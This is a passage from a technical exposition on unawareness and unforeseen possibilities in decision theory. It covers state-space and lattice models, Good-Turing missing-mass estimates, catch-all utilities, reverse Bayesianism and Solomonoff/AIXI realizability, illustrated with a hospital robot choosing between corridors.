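One of their models has four states, of which only state 1 is real. In state 1 the agent cannot rule out any of the four, while in each of the others it knows exactly which state holds. In state 1 it is aware only of events that contain all of states 2, 3 and 4 or none of them, so it is unaware of $\{2\}$. It is also unaware of $\{2\}$ in states 3 and 4, so $U(\{2\}) = \{1,3,4\}$. In state 3 the agent knows that the state is 3, and therefore knows that it is unaware of $\{2\}$, which violates KU-introspection.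 In state 1 all four conditions hold. The agent there knows that it is unaware of something, because it is unaware of something in all four states, but there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of.

So a standard model can represent unawareness, but only if it includes states that no sensible agent could be in. Fritz and Lederman reply that the alternative Dekel and colleagues sketch also has odd states, since in some of them "$p$ or not $p$" isn't true.

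Fritz and Lederman then prove their own theorem, which needs its conditions to hold at only one real state. Suppose that an agent who is aware of "not $p$" is also aware of $p$, and that one who is aware of "$p$ and $q$" is aware of both $p$ and $q$. Let the robot be aware of the event $C$, that the corridor is clear. $C$ is the same event as $C \cap \Omega$, so the robot is aware of $\Omega$, and therefore of its complement, the empty event $\emptyset$. The empty event is the same as $\emptyset \cap W$, so the robot is also aware of $W$, the event that the floor is wet.

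Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means, and they separate three senses:

- *Attending to something.* The inspector in the Holmes story understands perfectly well that the dog did nothing in the night, but he gives it no thought until Holmes mentions it.
- *Being able to conceive of something.* A person without the concept of a black hole cannot think about black holes, whatever he attends to.
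- *Being able to process a sentence.* The inspector might be unable to work out a very long logical formula about the dog, even though he has all the concepts in it.

The condition on "$p$ and $q$" may be right for processing sentences, but Fritz and Lederman reject it for the other two senses because standard models treat all contradictions as one event. In these models, there being a sheep and no sheep is the same event as there being a black hole and no black hole, and a person can conceive of that event without having the concept of a black hole. The hospital designer's unawareness is probably a lapse of attention, and the robot's is an inability to conceive. On Fritz and Lederman's account, standard models can represent both.

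In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) rejects necessitation instead. He argues that negative introspection implies necessitation, and that because unawareness violates negative introspection, it also violates necessitation. This doesn't follow, because necessitation can hold without negative introspection. In the Watson example, $K(\Omega) = \Omega$ even though Watson is unaware of $\{a\}$ in Rathke's sense. Rathke also proposes a new operator, $K'(E) = K(E) \setminus U(E)$, which takes the states where the agent knows $E$ and removes those where the agent is unaware of $E$. By his definition of $U$, the agent is never unaware of an event it knows, so $K'$ is the same as $K$.

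A year later, Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, granted that the standard $K$ always satisfies necessitation. He now assumed that $P(\omega)$ is empty wherever the agent is unaware of something, and changed the definition of knowledge so that an agent with an empty $P(\omega)$ knows nothing. The revised model is consistent and satisfies the conditions on unawareness in those states. But an agent in such a state is unaware of every event, including $\Omega$, so the model still doesn't describe a robot that sees a clear corridor and overlooks the water. Dekel and colleagues had already allowed for unawareness of every event in their result about monotonicity.

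### Awareness sets

An earlier approach adds awareness to the standard model. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version that economists usually cite, each state has an *awareness set*, which contains the sentences that the agent is aware of in that state. The agent knows a sentence *implicitly* if it knows it in the standard sense, and *explicitly* if the sentence is also in its awareness set.

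We can keep the four states of corridor A and give the robot an awareness set with only the sentences built from "clear". The robot then explicitly knows that the corridor is clear or not clear, but knows only implicitly that the floor is wet or not wet. These two statements are true in the same states, but the robot explicitly knows only one of them, so the theorem no longer applies to its explicit knowledge.

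Implicit knowledge is harder to explain. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Some writers interpret implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware, but Schipper objects that becoming aware of something may also change the agent's information.

The definition of explicit knowledge has also drawn criticism because it can count a conclusion as explicit when the agent reached it by reasoning within its implicit knowledge (Kubono and Tojo, 2025, *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*). For example, suppose the robot implicitly knows that the corridor floor is wet and that wet corridors are closed. If "closed" is in its awareness set and "wet" isn't, then under this definition it explicitly knows that the corridor is closed, even though it cannot think about the fact that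 this conclusion depends on. Kubono and Tojo revise the definition so that the states an agent can tell apart depend on what it is aware of.

### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single set of states with several, one for each vocabulary. With the words "clear" and "wet", corridor A needs four spaces:

- The richest space has the four states we started with.
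- A space for "clear" alone has two states, clear and blocked.
- A space for "wet" alone has two states, wet and dry.
- The poorest space has a single state with no description at all.

The spaces form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two spaces have a smallest space above both, which can express everything in either, and a largest space below both. Deleting a word from a state in a richer space projects it down to a state in a poorer one, so deleting "wet" projects "clear and wet" to "clear".

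There are nine states. The event "the floor is wet" contains three of them: "wet", "clear and wet", and "blocked and wet". Its negation contains the same three with "dry" in place of "wet". The remaining three ("clear", "blocked", and the state with no description) belong to neither, because their vocabulary has no terms for the condition of the floor. In the standard model, every state would have to belong to either the event or its negation.

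An agent in one space may consider possible only states from a less detailed space. The table shows three robots at the mouth of corridor A when the corridor is actually clear and wet.

| Robot | States it considers possible | Is the corridor clear? | Is the floor wet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has "clear" only, camera on | Clear | Knows that it is | Unaware |
| Has "clear" only, camera off | Clear; blocked | Uncertain | Unaware |
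| Has both words, camera on | Clear and wet; clear and dry | Knows that it is | Uncertain |

How uncertain the robot is depends on how many states it considers possible, and what it is unaware of depends on which space those states come from. Negative introspection fails for the first robot with respect to the wet floor but still holds for everything the robot is aware of.

The lattice satisfies plausibility, KU-introspection and AU-reflection, and the first three steps of the proof still hold. But the event "not known to be unaware of the wet floor" now contains only the six states that can express the condition of the floor. The proof therefore shows only that a robot unaware of the wet floor doesn't know this six-state event. This conclusion is correct, because the first robot considers only one state possible, and it isn't among the six.

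This structure also allows one agent to reason about what another is unaware of. Heifetz and colleagues describe a firm worth 100. Its owner has thought of a lawsuit that would reduce the value by 10, and a potential buyer has thought of an innovation that would add 10. Each is unaware of what the other has thought of, and each knows that the other is unaware of the possibility they have in mind. Both strictly prefer to trade at 100, and it is common knowledge that both are willing to. A standard partitional model excludes this combination of strict preference and common knowledge.

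The lattice grows quickly with the number of features. With ten yes-or-no features, the richest space has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and all the spaces together have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces* (Rathke, 2025) shows how to keep only the simplest descriptions of each event and recover the rest from them, which reduces the paper's small example from 15 events to 8.

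### Knowing whether anything is missing

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, asks whether an agent could find out by reflection that its knowledge is incomplete. He drops necessitation and keeps two assumptions, monotonicity and *truth*, which means that an agent can know only what is the case. He interprets $\neg K(\Omega)$ as the event that there is something the agent doesn't know, and proves that the agent never knows this event:

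$$K\neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset$$

Truth implies that any state where the agent knows $\neg K(\Omega)$ lies in $\neg K(\Omega)$. Monotonicity implies that the state also lies in $K(\Omega)$, because knowing any event implies knowing $\Omega$. No state can lie in both, so the agent never knows $\neg K(\Omega)$.

When the agent comes to know an event that it could not know before, it can tell that its earlier knowledge had a gap. But the same proof applies to its new knowledge, so it still cannot know that a gap remains. Once somebody adds "wet" to the robot's vocabulary, for example, the robot has evidence that its old vocabulary was incomplete, but it has no proof that the additional word is enough.

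The formal result is narrower than this interpretation. Under monotonicity, $\neg K(\Omega)$ is true only of an agent that doesn't know any event. The robot with the camera knows that corridor A is clear, so it has no gap by this definition. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can never learn that its list is incomplete. In Fritz and Lederman's four-state model, the agent knows that it is unaware of something but doesn't know what.

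### What a designer can do with these models

To draw the lattice for corridor A, a modeler must already have the word "wet". The porter could draw it and show precisely what the robot is unaware of, but he could also just tell the designer about the mop. Schipper makes a similar point about awareness sets, that the buyer of the firm would become aware of the lawsuit if we showed him the whole structure. Schipper likes the lattice partly because it contains each agent's own model. The robot's model consists of the space for "clear" and the space with no description, and neither includes water. Giving the robot that model adds nothing to its formulation, while giving it the whole lattice would add "wet", which is the repair the designer already needed to make.

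The models can still help a designer choose between repairs. French and Velázquez-Quesada, with a colleague, developed a logic that separates becoming aware of a proposition from learning whether it is true. Adding "wet" to the robot's vocabulary moves the robot from the first row of the table to the third, where it considers both a wet and a dry floor possible. A moisture sensor would then rule one of them out. If the designer installs the sensor without adding the word, the robot has no state for the reading to rule out. A model of knowledge alone doesn't determine how much probability the robot should give to a wet floor once it has the word.

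*Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) extends the lattice so that an agent without the missing word could still represent thoughts such as "there might exist something that I am unaware of". A robot with this extension could allow for the possibility that its list is too short, but it would still have no reason to think that the missing item affects corridor A more than corridor B.

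## Setting aside probability for the unforeseen

A robot that suspects its list is too short could add a column labeled "something else" to its table and treat it like any other column. Such an entry is a *catch-all*, a single hypothesis or outcome that stands for everything not listed. If the catch-all works, it turns incompleteness into ordinary uncertainty.

She first needs a probability and a payoff to fill in the column for "something else". She also needs a rule for changing the table when somebody finds out what one of the unlisted things is.

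### Estimating the probability of something new

Statisticians can estimate the probability without knowing what the unseen events are. Alan Turing devised the method for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a nurse keeps a log of the robot's trips through corridor A and describes what happened on each one, such as an uneventful trip, a parked bed or a spilled tray. After 1,000 trips, the log contains 12 kinds of event that happened exactly once. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the kinds that haven't happened yet. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen once, $N_1$, divided by the number of trips, $n$:

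$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1000} = 0.012$$

To see why, we can remove one trip from the log and ask whether its event would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. It would have been new only if no other trip had an event of that kind, which is true of exactly 12 trips.

The algebra is short. Let $p_i$ be the probability of event kind $i$ on any trip. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once in $n$ trips is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so

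$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Since $(1-p_i)^{n-1}$ is the chance that kind $i$ has not appeared in $n-1$ trips, the right-hand side is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ trips. With 1,000 trips, one trip more or less hardly changes this value. But the estimate is fairly rough: if five kinds appeared exactly twice, its standard error is about $\sqrt{12 + 2 \times 5}/1000$, or 0.005.

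The designer may have listed some events that haven't happened yet, such as a fire. If her list also includes everything in the log, the missing mass is an upper limit on the probability of what she left out.

The estimate of the missing mass depends heavily on how the nurse describes events. The robot's log contains only "clear" and "blocked", each of them hundreds of times, so the estimate from it would be 0. A nurse who wrote down the exact minute and the number of every parked bed would have 1,000 different entries and an estimate of 1. Somebody has to decide which events count as the same kind, and this decision is itself part of the formulation.

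The method also assumes that the trips are independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities. Suppose a burst pipe floods the corridor for 15 trips in a row. The log then has 15 entries for one kind of event, which adds nothing to $N_1$, although the staff would call it a single surprise.

A changing world causes a worse problem. Suppose a new cleaning firm takes over after the thousandth trip and starts leaving the floor wet on 2% of trips. The estimate is still 0.012, but the chance that the next trip brings something new is now about 0.032. If the firm had been there from the start, the log would contain about 20 wet floors, but the old trips were made before it took over and are not evidence about it.

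### What the estimate leaves out

Suppose that unforeseen events happen only in corridor A and are worth $v$ on average. Corridor A then beats corridor B if

$$0.988 \times 7 + 0.012v > 5$$

which requires $v$ to be above about −160. If the typical surprise is no worse than a blockage, at −20, corridor A is worth 6.68 and the robot should take it. If the typical surprise is as bad as a fall, at −500, corridor A is worth 0.92 and the robot should take B. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't tell us which of these is closer to the truth.

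The answer also depends on where surprises happen. If they are equally likely in both corridors, the values of both corridors include the term $0.012v$, and the robot takes A whatever $v$ is. Suppose instead that the nurse has logged only 200 trips through corridor B, with 4 kinds of event seen once. Her estimate of the probability of a surprise in B is 4/200 = 0.02, and B is worth $0.98 \times 5 + 0.02v$. Corridor A is now better for every $v$ below 252. A robot that assigns a low value to surprises would therefore keep choosing A, partly because it has less experience of B.

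If the nurse logs a payoff for every trip, she can also estimate what the unseen kinds of event contribute to the value of the corridor, by adding up the payoffs of the 12 single events and dividing by 1,000. By the same argument as before, this estimate is right on average, but it works badly for rare disasters. For example, an accident worth −50,000 that happens once in 10,000 trips lowers the value of corridor A by 5, which is enough to make B the better route. There is a 90% chance that a log of 1,000 trips doesn't contain the accident, in which case the estimate leaves it out. In most of the remaining cases, the log contains it once and the estimate subtracts 50 instead of 5.

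### The utility of "none of the above"

The economists Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, treat the value of the unknown as part of a person's preferences. In their main example, a patient chooses between two medications, each of which can succeed or fail. A state specifies the outcome of both medications, so there are four states. Karni and Vierø then add a third consequence, $x$, meaning "none of the above", to cover any side effects that nobody has thought of. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 states, and the patient can't fully describe the five that include $x$.

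They prove that if the patient's choices satisfy certain axioms, those choices determine a probability for each of the nine states and a utility for $x$. The utility is high if she is excited about the unknown and low if she fears it. Suppose success is worth 10 and failure 0. The old medication works 60% of the time and has no unforeseen results, so it is worth 6. The new one has a 5% chance of an unforeseen result and otherwise works 70% of the time, so it is worth $0.95 \times 7 + 0.05u$, where $u$ is the utility of $x$. The patient should take the new medication if $u$ is above −13. Without $x$ in her model, she would compare 7 with 6 and always take the new one.

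We could infer that she has $x$ in mind if she would rather bet on the new medication succeeding than on the old one, yet takes the old one. This would make no sense if she thought success and failure were the only possibilities, because taking a medication would then amount to betting on it.

Karni and Vierø explain why they didn't add $x$ to a standard model as one more outcome. A standard model requires the patient to rank every outcome as a sure thing, including "I certainly receive something I cannot describe". Nobody could settle such a bet if nothing new was discovered. In their own framework, a bet can include the new consequence only in states where there is one. A standard model also has a fixed set of states, so it cannot represent the probability of a discovery or changes in that probability.

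They suggest that the same method covers consequences a person knows about but has neglected. This fits the hospital designer, who has certainly seen a wet floor. But she can't use the theory to determine what $u$ should be. A timid robot and a reckless one can both satisfy the axioms, and the robot has no preferences about the unknown until she specifies them.

Karni and Vierø also describe a more drastic approach by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who divide surprises into favorable and unfavorable ones. In that model, every act open to an unfavorable surprise ranks below every act that is not. If only corridor A is open to unfavorable surprises, the robot takes B even if the chance of a surprise in A is one in a billion. This removes the need for an exact $v$ by treating it as worse than anything on the list, but ignoring the probability of a surprise seems a serious drawback.

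### Surprises in causal models

A catch-all can also stand for an unknown cause. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that chooses actions while unsure which variables affect which others. The first example is a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. In his causal model, the bounty leads people to hunt cobras, and the outcome is worth −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing. In fact, people also breed cobras to collect the bounty, some escape, and the outcome is worth −5.

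The governor gave no probability to any model that could explain this. Halpern and colleagues therefore give him a set of fallback beliefs, called a *conditional probability system*, which determines what he will believe after observing something he had thought impossible. They interpret these beliefs as an outside analyst's description of how he would react. The governor doesn't anticipate them, so they can't help him decide whether to offer the bounty.

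They then consider an agent that does expect to be surprised. It has a probability $\xi(a)$ that action $a$ will lead to something it can't explain, and a value $v^*$ for what happens from then on. Simplifying their notation, the value of $a$ is

$$V(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a))\,\big[\,r(a) + \delta V'\,\big]$$

where $r(a)$ is the expected payoff now, $V'$ is the expected value of continuing with the best actions, and $\delta$ is a discount factor. The agent also has a rule, $\tau$, for revising $\xi$ after each observation.

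For a single trip with $\xi$ = 0.012 in corridor A and 0 in corridor B, this gives the same threshold of about −160. For repeated trips, $v^*$ must also include the value of later trips. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.99, $\xi$ stays the same from trip to trip, and the robot will use corridor B after any surprise. The later trips are then worth 0.99 × 5/0.01 = 495, so the robot should take A only if $v^*$ is above about −160 + 495 = 335. The surprise is the same in both cases, so a designer who considers only the accident could easily set $v^*$ hundreds of points too low for repeated trips.

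A high $v^*$ encourages the agent to experiment. In their second example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe that the sun wouldn't otherwise rise. They never skip the ritual, so they never find out that they are wrong. They value a day with the ritual at 9 and expect a day without it to be worth 0. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and they see a 10% chance that skipping it once would lead to something inexplicable. Performing the ritual forever is worth 90, while skipping it once is worth $0.1v^* + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 90$, or $0.1v^* + 72.9$. They should skip it only if $v^*$ is above 171, nearly twice the value of always performing the ritual. Halpern and colleagues point out that the prospect of novelty is appealing only when the known options have low value.

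In this model, $\xi$, $\tau$ and $v^*$ are all inputs. The designer could get $\xi$ for each corridor from the nurse's log, and recalculating the estimate after every trip could serve as $\tau$, but she would have to choose $v^*$ herself.

### Learning about a catch-all

An agent normally revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of the new evidence under each hypothesis. For a catch-all, it is hard to say what that probability is. Suppose a sensor reports that the robot's wheels are slipping, which happens on 1% of ordinary trips. If "something else" would also cause this report 1% of the time, the probability of the catch-all stays at 0.012. If it would cause the report half the time, the probability rises to

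$$\frac{0.012 \times 0.5}{0.012 \times 0.5 + 0.988 \times 0.01} = 0.38$$

The catch-all covers both a wet floor and a flickering light, but wheel slip would be strong evidence of the first and no evidence of the second, so it is unclear how much wheel slip should raise the catch-all's probability. A designer could reduce this problem by giving the agent a very large set of definite hypotheses, so that the catch-all covers less.

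Bayes' rule also can't split a column in two or add a new one. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for revising probabilities when the list of states grows. The probabilities of the old states shrink in proportion to make room for the new ones, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the porter tells the designer about the mop and she gives "wet floor" a probability of 0.02. The probabilities of clear and blocked then fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.882 and 0.098, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The rule reverses Bayes' rule in the sense that if the designer later learned that the floor was dry, updating by Bayes' rule would restore 0.9 and 0.1.

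Under the main axiom behind the rule, becoming aware of wet floors shouldn't change which of two bets the designer prefers if both pay the same amount when the floor is wet. Her preference depends only on what the bets pay in the old states, and the odds she would accept between those states reveal the ratio of their probabilities.

Karni and Vierø apply the idea to three kinds of discovery:

- **A new consequence**, such as the arrival of syphilis in Europe, adds new states.
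- **A new action** divides each old state according to what the action would lead to. If the designer adds the lift, "corridor A clear" splits into a case where the lift works and a case where it doesn't. Together they keep the old probability of 0.9.
- **A new link** between a known action and a known consequence makes a state possible that the agent had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the disease, but they didn't know that one contributed to the other.

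The rule doesn't determine the 0.02. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the agent's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but a Bayesian agent needs starting probabilities only once, while this agent needs a new number after every discovery. The robot's choice depends on that number. If the designer gave a wet floor a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.02, corridor A would be worth 5.48 and the robot would still take it.

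In their later model, the agent must also decide whether and how to revise the probability of $x$. Suppose the robot starts with a catch-all probability of 0.012, then discovers that loose ceiling tiles can fall into its path, with a probability of 0.004. The table gives one possible revision for each attitude.

| | Clear | Blocked | Loose tile | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.8892 | 0.0988 | – | 0.012 |
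| After, expecting fewer surprises | 0.8892 | 0.0988 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| After, expecting as many | 0.8856 | 0.0984 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| After, expecting more | 0.8784 | 0.0976 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

Clear is nine times as probable as blocked in every row. Karni and Vierø allow all of these attitudes. Explorers who mapped an unknown region of the Earth had less left to discover, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA made people think they were more ignorant than they had supposed. The Good-Turing estimate rises after a discovery. If the nurse sees a new kind of event, the estimate goes from 12/1,000 to 13/1,001. If the nurse instead sees one of the 12 kinds of event seen only once before, it falls to 11/1,001.

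Even knowing the probability of a fall in corridor A may not be enough to fill in the new table, because each state describes what would happen in both corridors. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that this probability is enough if the results of different actions are statistically independent. Suppose corridor B is crowded on 5% of trips. If a fall in A has a probability of 0.02, then "fall in A, B crowded" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. But if the cleaners always park their trolley in B while they mop A, that state has a probability of 0.02. In the paper's medical example, catching HIV from a shared needle and catching it from unprotected sex are not independent, because both depend on how common the virus is.

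### Discoveries that bear on the old possibilities

Reverse Bayesianism assumes that a new possibility takes probability from the old ones without changing their relative probabilities. This assumption often fails. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) gives the example of an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. She thinks she has an even chance of competing next month if she takes it, and will have to wait until next year if she doesn't. She then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If she takes it, she certainly won't compete next month and may never compete again.

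The discovery adds a new consequence and rules out an old state that had a probability of 0.5. Karni and colleagues therefore weaken the rule so that it preserves ratios only among old states that are still possible. Only one such state is left here, the one where she competes next year whether or not she takes the drug, so there is no ratio to preserve. The weaker rule allows any division of probability between that state and the new one.

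Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue more generally that rationality does not require reverse Bayesianism. They imagine someone wondering which film a cinema will show. She thinks that a German film is twice as likely as a French one, and that the film will be a thriller or a comedy. If she realizes that the language could be easy or difficult, she divides her old possibilities more finely, which they call *refinement*. If she realizes that the film could be a drama, she adds possibilities she had excluded, which they call *expansion*. In both cases it seems natural that German should still be twice as likely as French. But if thinking of dramas reminds her that this cinema tends to show French ones, she should raise the probability of a French film relative to a German one.

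Similarly, when the hospital porter mentions the mop, the designer may realize that cleaners bring a trolley, which can block the corridor. If she had guessed the 0.1 for "blocked" by thinking about parked beds, she should now raise it relative to "clear". If the 0.1 came from a long log of trips, the log already includes the trolleys and she has no reason to change the ratio. She can't tell from the old probabilities alone which case she is in.

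Steele and Stefánsson think this problem has no general solution. On their account, an agent whose awareness grows replaces its whole space of possibilities with a new one, so it may also come to understand the old propositions differently. There is then no clear line between the beliefs the discovery affects and those it doesn't.

They do accept a restricted rule, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities if both are incompatible with the new ones, or if supposing that one of the new ones is true would not change the ratio. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) tests this rule with two examples.

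In Mahtani's first example, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. You know that Bob is a tenant, so "the singer is a tenant" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The unrestricted rule keeps the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" in the same ratio, so they must remain equal. This leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant, even though you now think the singer could be that person.

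The restricted rule does better. The landlord and Bob are both incompatible with the other tenant, so they stay equally probable, but "a tenant" may become more probable. You could give the landlord, Bob and the other tenant a probability of 1/3 each, which seems sensible.

Her second example has the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. Heads and lion each have a probability of 0.5. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The restricted rule again keeps the two old possibilities equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads and lion get 0.45 each, and tails as a whole gets 0.55. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from lion's.

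A rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities can't give the right answer in both cases. Mahtani concludes that we also need to consider the attitudes a person is already disposed to have toward possibilities she hasn't thought of. For example, before you had heard of the Stonehenge design, you were already disposed to treat any picture on the tails side as a kind of tails.

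### Replies to the counterexamples

One reply is to revise in two steps, first giving the other tenant a probability of zero, which preserves the old ratios, and then raising it as you learn more. Mahtani answers that the second step can't be ordinary Bayesian learning, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Another reply is that "a tenant" changes its meaning once there may be two, so the rule that preserves the old ratios doesn't apply to it. She warns that if every discovery changed the meaning of the old propositions, that rule would have no content.

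Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from her cases. He separates changing the list of possibilities from extending one's beliefs to the new list, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. In the coin example, this would mean first settling that Stonehenge is a subdivision of tails, after which the probabilities are easy to assign. Most of the difficulty would then lie in the first stage, where a designer has to decide how the new possibility relates to the old ones.

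De Canson takes a more conservative position in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defending orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that it needs defective catch-alls. She argues that awareness always grows by refinement, as a person becomes able to make finer distinctions among possibilities that were there all along. The robot would then have to take the probability of "wet floor" from existing columns. The catch-all holds only 0.012, so if "wet floor" has a probability of 0.02, at least 0.008 would have to come from "clear" or "blocked".

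The designer may not need to settle this dispute to choose a corridor. If "clear" meant only that nothing stood in the way, it included the case of a wet floor. Clear and dry then gets a probability of 0.88, blocked stays at 0.1, and corridor A is worth 8.8 − 2 − 10 = −3.2, compared with −3.14 under reverse Bayesianism. The choice of method changes the corridor's value by 0.06, while raising the probability of a wet floor from 0.3% to 2% lowers it by more than 8.

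### Tests with people

The experimental evidence on reverse Bayesianism is limited. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2021 working paper by Becker and others whose results are consistent with it. Two other experiments tested a related assumption, that becoming aware of new possibilities doesn't change a person's attitude to familiar risks. According to Karni and Vierø, Ma and Schipper could not reject this assumption, but Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that exposure to an environment with unknown states affected people's choices among risks. Ma and Schipper suggest that participants in the other experiment probably suspected that more surprises were coming. If so, their attitude to the unknown may have changed, rather than their attitude to risk. That would fit the model with $x$, but it also shows that the two attitudes are hard to separate in a laboratory.

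Research on causal learning suggests that people may not keep a full set of probabilities to revise. Halpern and colleagues cite Bramley and others (2017), who argue that people hold a single hypothesis about how a system works and make small changes to it when it fails. Someone who reasons this way has no ratios between the probabilities of rival hypotheses to preserve.

Chakravarty and colleagues report a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi (2018), who show that when a new consequence appears, the theory makes no unique prediction about choices among the actions people can actually take. After learning about the mop, for example, the robot could give a wet floor a probability of 2% and switch to corridor B, or give it 0.3% and stay with A, and either choice is compatible with the rule. To test the rule, an experimenter would have to elicit the probabilities themselves, for instance by offering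 bets on whether the corridor is clear or blocked.

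## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

A designer could give the agent enough definite hypotheses to cover every possibility, leaving nothing for a catch-all hypothesis. All the agent's ignorance would then be ordinary uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. This is the strongest case for reducing incompleteness to uncertainty, and theorists have worked it out in detail.

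### Every computable world

Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealized computer that can run any program. If we feed it random coin flips as its program, a particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A program of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The probability of a sequence of observations $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

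$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This is the *universal prior*. It favors simple explanations but gives some weight to every computable one. Programs can use further coin flips as a source of randomness, so the prior also covers worlds that involve chance, such as a hospital where beds block a corridor on 10% of trips.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that uses this prior to choose actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule as

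$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. The bracket is the total reward from the current step through the last step, $m$. The final sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would respond to those actions with those observations and rewards. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent plans its best action for everything it might observe. The agent is again maximizing expected utility, with every computable environment among its hypotheses.

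If the hospital robot could use this rule, its designers would not have to list a wet floor as a possibility. In some of the programs, corridor A has a hidden condition that makes the robot fall on 2% of trips. After enough falls, these programs would have most of the weight, and the robot would avoid the corridor, even without a variable labeled "wet".

### Why a true hypothesis is enough for prediction

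The method relies on *realizability*, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and has some probability from the start. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$, and let $h(e)$ be the probability of the evidence $e$ under it. The agent's own probability for the evidence, $P(e)$, is an average over all its hypotheses, so it is at least $\pi(h)h(e)$. Taking logarithms gives

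$$-\log P(e) \le -\log h(e) - \log \pi(h)$$

The left side is the agent's total prediction error on a logarithmic scale. It can exceed the error of $h$ by at most $-\log \pi(h)$, however long the agent runs. If the true world is a program of 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of 1/2 to something that was certain under the true program adds one bit to the error, so the agent can make that mistake at most 1,000 times.

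Hutter proved a similar result for rewards. If the true environment has positive prior probability, the value an agent expects from the policy it follows converges to that policy's real value (cited in Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*). The result doesn't cover policies the agent never follows.

### A coin with two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.8, and considers them equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of 0.3 by

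$$\frac{0.3^{50} \times 0.7^{50}}{0.8^{50} \times 0.2^{50}} = \left(\frac{0.21}{0.16}\right)^{50} = 1.3125^{50} \approx 800{,}000$$

Typical data from a fair coin have now made the agent almost certain of a false hypothesis. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the factor is about 10⁵⁹.

The bound on prediction error still holds, since the agent does at most one bit worse in total than the 0.3 hypothesis. But that hypothesis does about 0.126 bits per toss worse than the truth, a gap that reaches roughly 1,260 bits after 10,000 tosses and keeps growing. If the agent had also given the fair coin a prior probability of 0.001, the first 100 tosses would have raised that probability to 0.92.

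The agent may keep switching between wrong hypotheses instead of settling on one. Suppose its two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7. If the coin is actually fair, the tosses favor neither hypothesis on average. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 100 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which makes the odds nearly 5,000 to 1 for one hypothesis. As tossing continues, the favored hypothesis will switch infinitely often. Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among the problems that can occur without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages, and mistakes about hidden variables and causes.

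### Berk's result and its successors

Robert Berk described the general pattern in 1966. According to Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Berk and later writers established that an agent whose hypotheses are all false learns the one closest to the truth, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $g$ and a hypothesis $p$, this is

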